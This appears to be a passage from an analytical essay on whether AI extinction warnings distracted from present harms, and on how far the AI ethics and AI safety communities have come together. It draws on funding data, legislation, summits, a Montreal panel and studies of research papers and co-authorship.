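Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the wave of warnings. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but not against slower effects, because foundations can take months to approve a grant and the data stop at the end of 2023. Three recipients are a small sample, and no similar grant followed MacArthur's large grant to DAIR in the data. The figures also cannot show whether ethics groups would have received more if nobody had talked about extinction. The person who compiled them works in AI governance, leans towards the safety side, and called each strand of the evidence weak on its own.

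*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, names five influences on what companies and universities choose to study, including legal duties and commercial interests. A company works on discrimination because the law forbids it, and on reliability because customers want it. If research topics are chosen this way, some present harms would be neglected even if nobody had warned of extinction. The paper does not test how much each influence matters, leaving that to future work.

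Work on present harms and work on existential risk sometimes compete for engineers' time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concedes that removing bias from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but nearly useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

### Legislators and summits

Joy Buolamwini wrote in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers above existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". There was soon a major test. At the end of that month President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs along with more distant dangers, and Buolamwini welcomed its breadth. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

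California is a sharper comparison because its lawmakers dealt with both kinds of risk in 2024. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* treats the legislature's passage of SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk, as a sign of how influential such worries had become. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed several others on deepfakes and other fake content. He objected that SB 1047 could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. Bills on present harms did better in this case, although a count of signed bills leaves out any that legislators didn't have time to write.

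Newsom's first objection also counts against the view that extinction talk serves the companies. Bristow and colleagues record critics' view that such talk lets companies appear to call for regulation while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance. A company might well gain from vague talk about distant dangers, but it gains much less when legislators turn that talk into duties that apply to its own models. Companies can also resist regulation more directly, by lobbying. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that AI companies and their allies held over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, and blames lobbying for weak and delayed rules in several countries. The paper doesn't test this claim, but lobbying could hold back laws on present harms whatever the public hears about extinction.

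The best evidence that warnings of extinction distract from present harms comes from international meetings. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. A committee of the House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

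Such agendas matter even if public concern does not change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction among individuals, but the effect on institutions is still an open question.

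Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, no longer thinks the distraction argument holds even for policy. When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because of American policy since the Biden order. His evidence comes from the United States, which has its own AI companies and the power to regulate them. The British organisers' division of labour suits such countries well but suits a country like Kenya much less, because the companies whose systems spread misinformation there are mostly abroad, and an international summit may be one of the few places where its government can question them.

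## Whether the joint lists brought the ethics and safety communities together

Hinton and Bengio named the worries of both the ethics and safety communities in the same talks. Whether that brought the communities closer depends on what they would have to share to count as closer. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three meanings of "bridging". Researchers can share problems, such as how to find out why a model gave a particular answer; institutions and the personal ties that form there; or values, such as how much people not yet born should count.

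Any of these can happen without the others. Two researchers can belong to the same association without ever attending the same session, or support the same audit law for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that bringing the communities together is always desirable, because separate communities can follow lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken.

### Proposals made before 2023

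Calls for reconciliation are much older than the lectures. Replying to an already bitter quarrel, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between short-term and long-term threats, because some actions address both (Baum, 2016). His later paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), proposed a different dividing line, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, whether now or later, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake.

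Baum recommended that societalists work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. He also recommended joint technical research that is useful for any AI system, such as that described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and joint efforts to help governments hire people who understand AI and set up lasting institutions. He advised starting with present issues, which interest AI researchers and officials more, and expected the habit of caring to last until advanced AI became a present issue too. His recommendations include no obvious role for companies that develop AI for profit, which Hinton and many ethics researchers now blame for much of the danger.

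Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), saw little competition for money or talent, because the two kinds of work attract different people. Someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence. This is a reason to expect the communities to coexist peacefully but remain separate. She thought they might compete for media attention, and suggested that giving nearly all the airtime to current concerns would, in theory, solve that.

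In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, argued that people worried about the distant future should study present policies and collaborations, which could shape what happens later. They also argued that people worried about the present could learn from the first group's forecasting and contingency planning.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to rely less on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They replaced the labels with four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The questions cover subjects that the labels obscure, such as whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could become irreversible. They also asked researchers to state their assumptions and to find out why others have different priorities. Their example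 of a wasted argument is the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's reply to Bostrom, which cited a survey of experts who did not expect superhuman AI soon, even though Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon.

Another paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. This requires less agreement than Baum's shared norms and seems more realistic for people who disagree about whether AI could ever escape control.

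Hinton's short lists did little of what Prunkl and Whittlestone had recommended. At the Nobel banquet, he indicated roughly when each danger would arise, but not how certain it was or how many people it would affect. Bengio followed their recommendations more closely in Montreal, where he also compared his three groups by uncertainty and severity.

### How the Montreal panellists answered Bengio

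Bengio prompted the Montreal discussion of August 2023 because he wanted researchers from other disciplines to consider the risks. Seven specialists took part, and Obvia later published written answers from five of them and the moderator. The answers from Caroline Lequesne, Sonja Solomun and Jocelyn Maclure are an unusually good record of how people outside AI safety responded to a joint list.

Lequesne, a professor of public law at Université Côte d'Azur, called the darkest scenarios possible, "even probable", but unproven. She wanted governments to prepare for them without spending all their political energy on it, and complained that recent debates had sacrificed the present to a hypothetical future. People were already using AI to manipulate public opinion and make pornographic deepfakes. She wrote that leaders who neglected these harms would show ignorance of the vulnerable people who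 suffer first and indulgence towards the companies and public bodies responsible.

Solomun, deputy director of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, saw a central risk in the imbalance of power between the people who decide how AI works and those it affects. A handful of companies were making decisions for billions of people. She wanted to ban some uses, such as making people submit to surveillance before they can get housing or education. She did not mention loss of control in her answer about the main risks.

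Maclure, a philosopher at McGill, separated the risks of current AI from those of a possible general AI. He took the risks of existing systems very seriously, including discrimination without malice and the deliberate spread of falsehoods. But he did not think recent progress made an uncontrollable superintelligence imminent "or even likely", and he saw no good reason to believe that inorganic entities without a will of their own would try to dominate humanity.

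The panellists agreed most about power and regulation. Bengio wrote that high computing costs and scarce talent were already concentrating power in very few companies, a complaint close to Solomun's. He called for mandatory audits and for non-profit organisations to develop AI for the public good. Solomun wanted an independent regulator and audits before deployment. Maclure wanted binding laws and taxes on large web companies, while Lequesne praised the European Union for drafting rules that covered both present and future risks. According to the organisers, all the contributors recognised the need for international governance.

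They also noted a disagreement about whether loss of control was plausible and how much priority it deserved, and attributed it partly to different views of intelligence. That explanation fits Maclure, who thought some properties of intelligence might require living cells. Bengio saw no reason to believe human intelligence was the highest possible, although he expected any intelligence to have limits. Progress in AI since 2023 has made Maclure's forecast much harder to defend. Maclure's point about will is separate, but Hinton's argument about sub-goals does not depend on it.

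Lequesne's objection is different because it concerns how governments divide their attention. She could accept everything Bengio said about future machines and still hold it. More capable AI would not refute her objection, because it makes preparation more urgent but may also multiply the harms she wanted leaders to deal with first.

Solomun engaged most directly with Bengio's own ideas. She took up his word "misalignment" and argued that reducing harm would not solve the problem, because a system always favours some political choices. She concluded that people should first ask whether anyone should use it at all. She was asking who gets to decide what a system should do. A safety researcher could make every system do exactly what its operator wanted without answering that question.

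The panel is good evidence that a joint list can start a serious conversation, but much weaker evidence about whether the lists brought the two communities together, because Bengio's institute helped organise the event and the participants had agreed to discuss his concerns.

### The false-choice argument

That autumn, the journalist Garrison Lovely put the distraction argument to Bengio in an interview for Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Bengio called the split between the AI ethics and AI safety communities "a sad division" and rejected the choice between the two. He compared it to choosing between cutting carbon emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, when people have to do both. He also said concentrated power was behind many current harms, so his new concerns continued his eight years of work with philosophers and social scientists.

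Bengio is right that people can want both, but a government that accepts his climate comparison still has to decide how to divide its spending between sea walls and cutting emissions. His argument refutes the claim that society should deal with only one kind of risk, but it does not answer Lequesne, who wanted both and thought the balance was wrong. Bengio also called the opposing view "not an honest argument", which was a poor way to win over the people he hoped would work with him.

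Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, gave the argument a firmer basis by looking for causes shared by present harms and existential risk. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A health system's algorithm was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A more powerful system that pursued the wrong measure could do far more damage. The other cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly and with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

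From these causes Brauner and Chan derived four remedies:

- public control over the supply of computing power and data
- independent audits of AI laboratories
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no AI in very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for research on safety, transparency and social effects

They conceded that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Both had helped draft the one-sentence statement on extinction and collect signatures for it. The statement did not describe any such common ground with ethics researchers, and they published this case for joint work more than two months later, in response to critics.

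Bristow and colleagues also find that the two camps agree about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. The researchers see a root disagreement in how likely AI is to escape control. They argue that debate goes better with "surprising validators", people whose mixture of views helps each side understand the other. Bengio was well placed to be one, because he had worked on discrimination before he warned of extinction. Hinton had no comparable record, and his CNN remark about Gebru's concerns made him unlikely to fill that role for her colleagues.

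### Measuring the distance in research papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for bridging between the ethics and safety communities in 3,555 papers available by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and organisations, and individual researchers.

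A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. *Integration* measures how far it connects the two fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

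| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

In all, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on the wiring of a neural network or on a fairness formula counts as disengaged simply because its subject gave the writers no reason to mention the other field. The figure shows how rarely researchers discuss the division, but it doesn't measure how much they resent each other.

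The rarer modes are more informative about attitudes. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that talk of future threats obscures present harm. Safety papers were more likely to bridge or coexist. Researchers who accuse another field of taking attention from their own have more reason to attack it directly, so this difference doesn't show that safety researchers are more open-minded.

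Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores against their own for all 172 papers it first placed in the rarer modes and for 100 disengaged ones. Agreement was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were convinced. This raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also means the later values are not an independent check. The sample of 100 disengaged papers is also small. Even if it contained no mistakes, up to about 3 per cent of all disengaged papers could belong elsewhere. That would be roughly 100 papers, compared with the 163 in the rarer modes.

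AI ethics and AI safety share more problems than their engagement with each other suggests. Both fields study unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They overlap most directly on values. About 31 per cent of papers that bridged the two fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of papers that did not engage with the other field. None of the bridging papers covered robustness to hostile inputs, although a fifth of the others did. Researchers who work across both fields mostly discuss which values AI should serve and how to govern it, rather than engineering.

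Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of shared arguments. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select the relevant papers from a set of 102,329 conference papers. They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one selected paper. The study counted the collaborations within each community and examined the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of these chains.

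Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the communities depends on a small elite. However, when they kept the same network and assigned the labels at random, their measure of this concentration was still 52.9 per cent, so most of it arises because a few academics have very many co-authors. The distance between the communities is better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, against 21.5 per cent with random labels, so the communities are further apart than chance would make them, but not drastically.

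### Which mode a list belongs to

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh designed their modes for research papers, but the modes also help describe the lectures. A joint list is closest to compartmentalised coexistence, in which people acknowledge another group's concerns without examining how those concerns relate to their own. In his Nobel banquet speech, for example, Hinton did not mention anyone who disagreed about the order of the dangers he listed. The speech would not even qualify as coexistence under the stricter scoring rules, which require an explicit argument that the two fields' concerns are connected and do not count covering topics from both fields as engagement. Under those rules, a bare list scores low on both scales and counts as disengaged.

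Bengio went further in his testimony to the US Senate, arguing that misalignment could cause both a biased vision system and a machine beyond control. But he did not discuss what ethics researchers thought of that explanation, so the testimony also fits coexistence. His false-choice argument is closer to critical bridging because it addresses the dispute directly and offers a common cause. In his CNN remark, Hinton engaged with the ethics field only to rank it lower, which is closest to confrontation, though much milder than that name suggests.

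Coexistence is useful because groups that agree to set aside their quarrel can still ask a legislature for the same law. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, however, that people can mention another community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. Their data offer weak evidence of this. Papers in the three rarer modes mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but less often offered methods for making AI fairer. The individual differences were not statistically significant after correction. Hinton's lists have the same imbalance, since he repeatedly named bias but asked researchers to work on control.

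### Shared institutions and signatures

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the clearest attempt to give the two communities a shared professional body. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a sign that the communities have begun to bridge their divide. Roytburg and Miller also welcome it, but complain that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, an arrangement Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give as an example of coexistence. The association gives researchers a place to meet. That is a real change, but it is not yet good evidence that they work together.

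The International AI Safety Report is stronger evidence of joint work. Roytburg and Miller list Hinton and Stuart Russell among the contributors to its January 2025 edition, along with Arvind Narayanan, who had once accepted the distraction argument. Yet Roytburg and Miller accuse such reports of focusing on control and existential risk and largely neglecting bias. This is unfair to the 2025 edition, which covered bias and gave little space to loss of control, but it fits the narrower 2026 edition better.

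Signatures are harder to interpret. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, according to Bristow and colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller treat this broad support as common ground between the fields. They also cite the founding of DAIR, Gebru's institute, as a sign that both fields criticize unrestrained AI. But Gebru and her co-authors had attacked the letter. They supported some of the same policies as the signatories but did not want to appear alongside them.

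Hinton and Bengio were the first signatories of the May 2023 statement on extinction, followed by Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies. Those company leaders' names gave ethics researchers who blame the companies for present harms a reason not to sign. Brauner and Chan pointed out, however, that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. That October, *Managing AI Risks* covered social harms as well as loss of control, but the famous co-authors Obsolete highlights, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, came from neither community. A missing name proves little, because a published list doesn't show who refused and who was never asked.

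### The missing link to the lectures

None of this evidence can show what effect Hinton's and Bengio's lectures had. Baum, Krakovna and others had proposed joint work years earlier, and the 2015 open letter had already combined near-term and long-term problems, so some researchers would have kept trying to bring the two communities together without the lectures. People who join a mixed association or panel may also have been open to the other side before they heard either man speak. The survey experiments on extinction warnings tested members of the public, not researchers in the two fields.

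Roytburg and Miller's network combines papers from 2020 to 2025, so it does not show whether collaboration increased after the warnings began. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers by year and found that the language of the two fields was becoming more similar, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may explain some of the recent change.

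The Montreal panel has the most direct connection, since it probably would not have taken place without Bengio's concern. Even there, he brought the panellists together by inviting them to a discussion, not by giving a lecture.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated data, so another researcher could count the bridging papers by year and see how many cite Hinton or Bengio. A rise in bridging papers after May 2023 would still be difficult to attribute to Hinton and Bengio, because ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier and given both communities the same systems to study.
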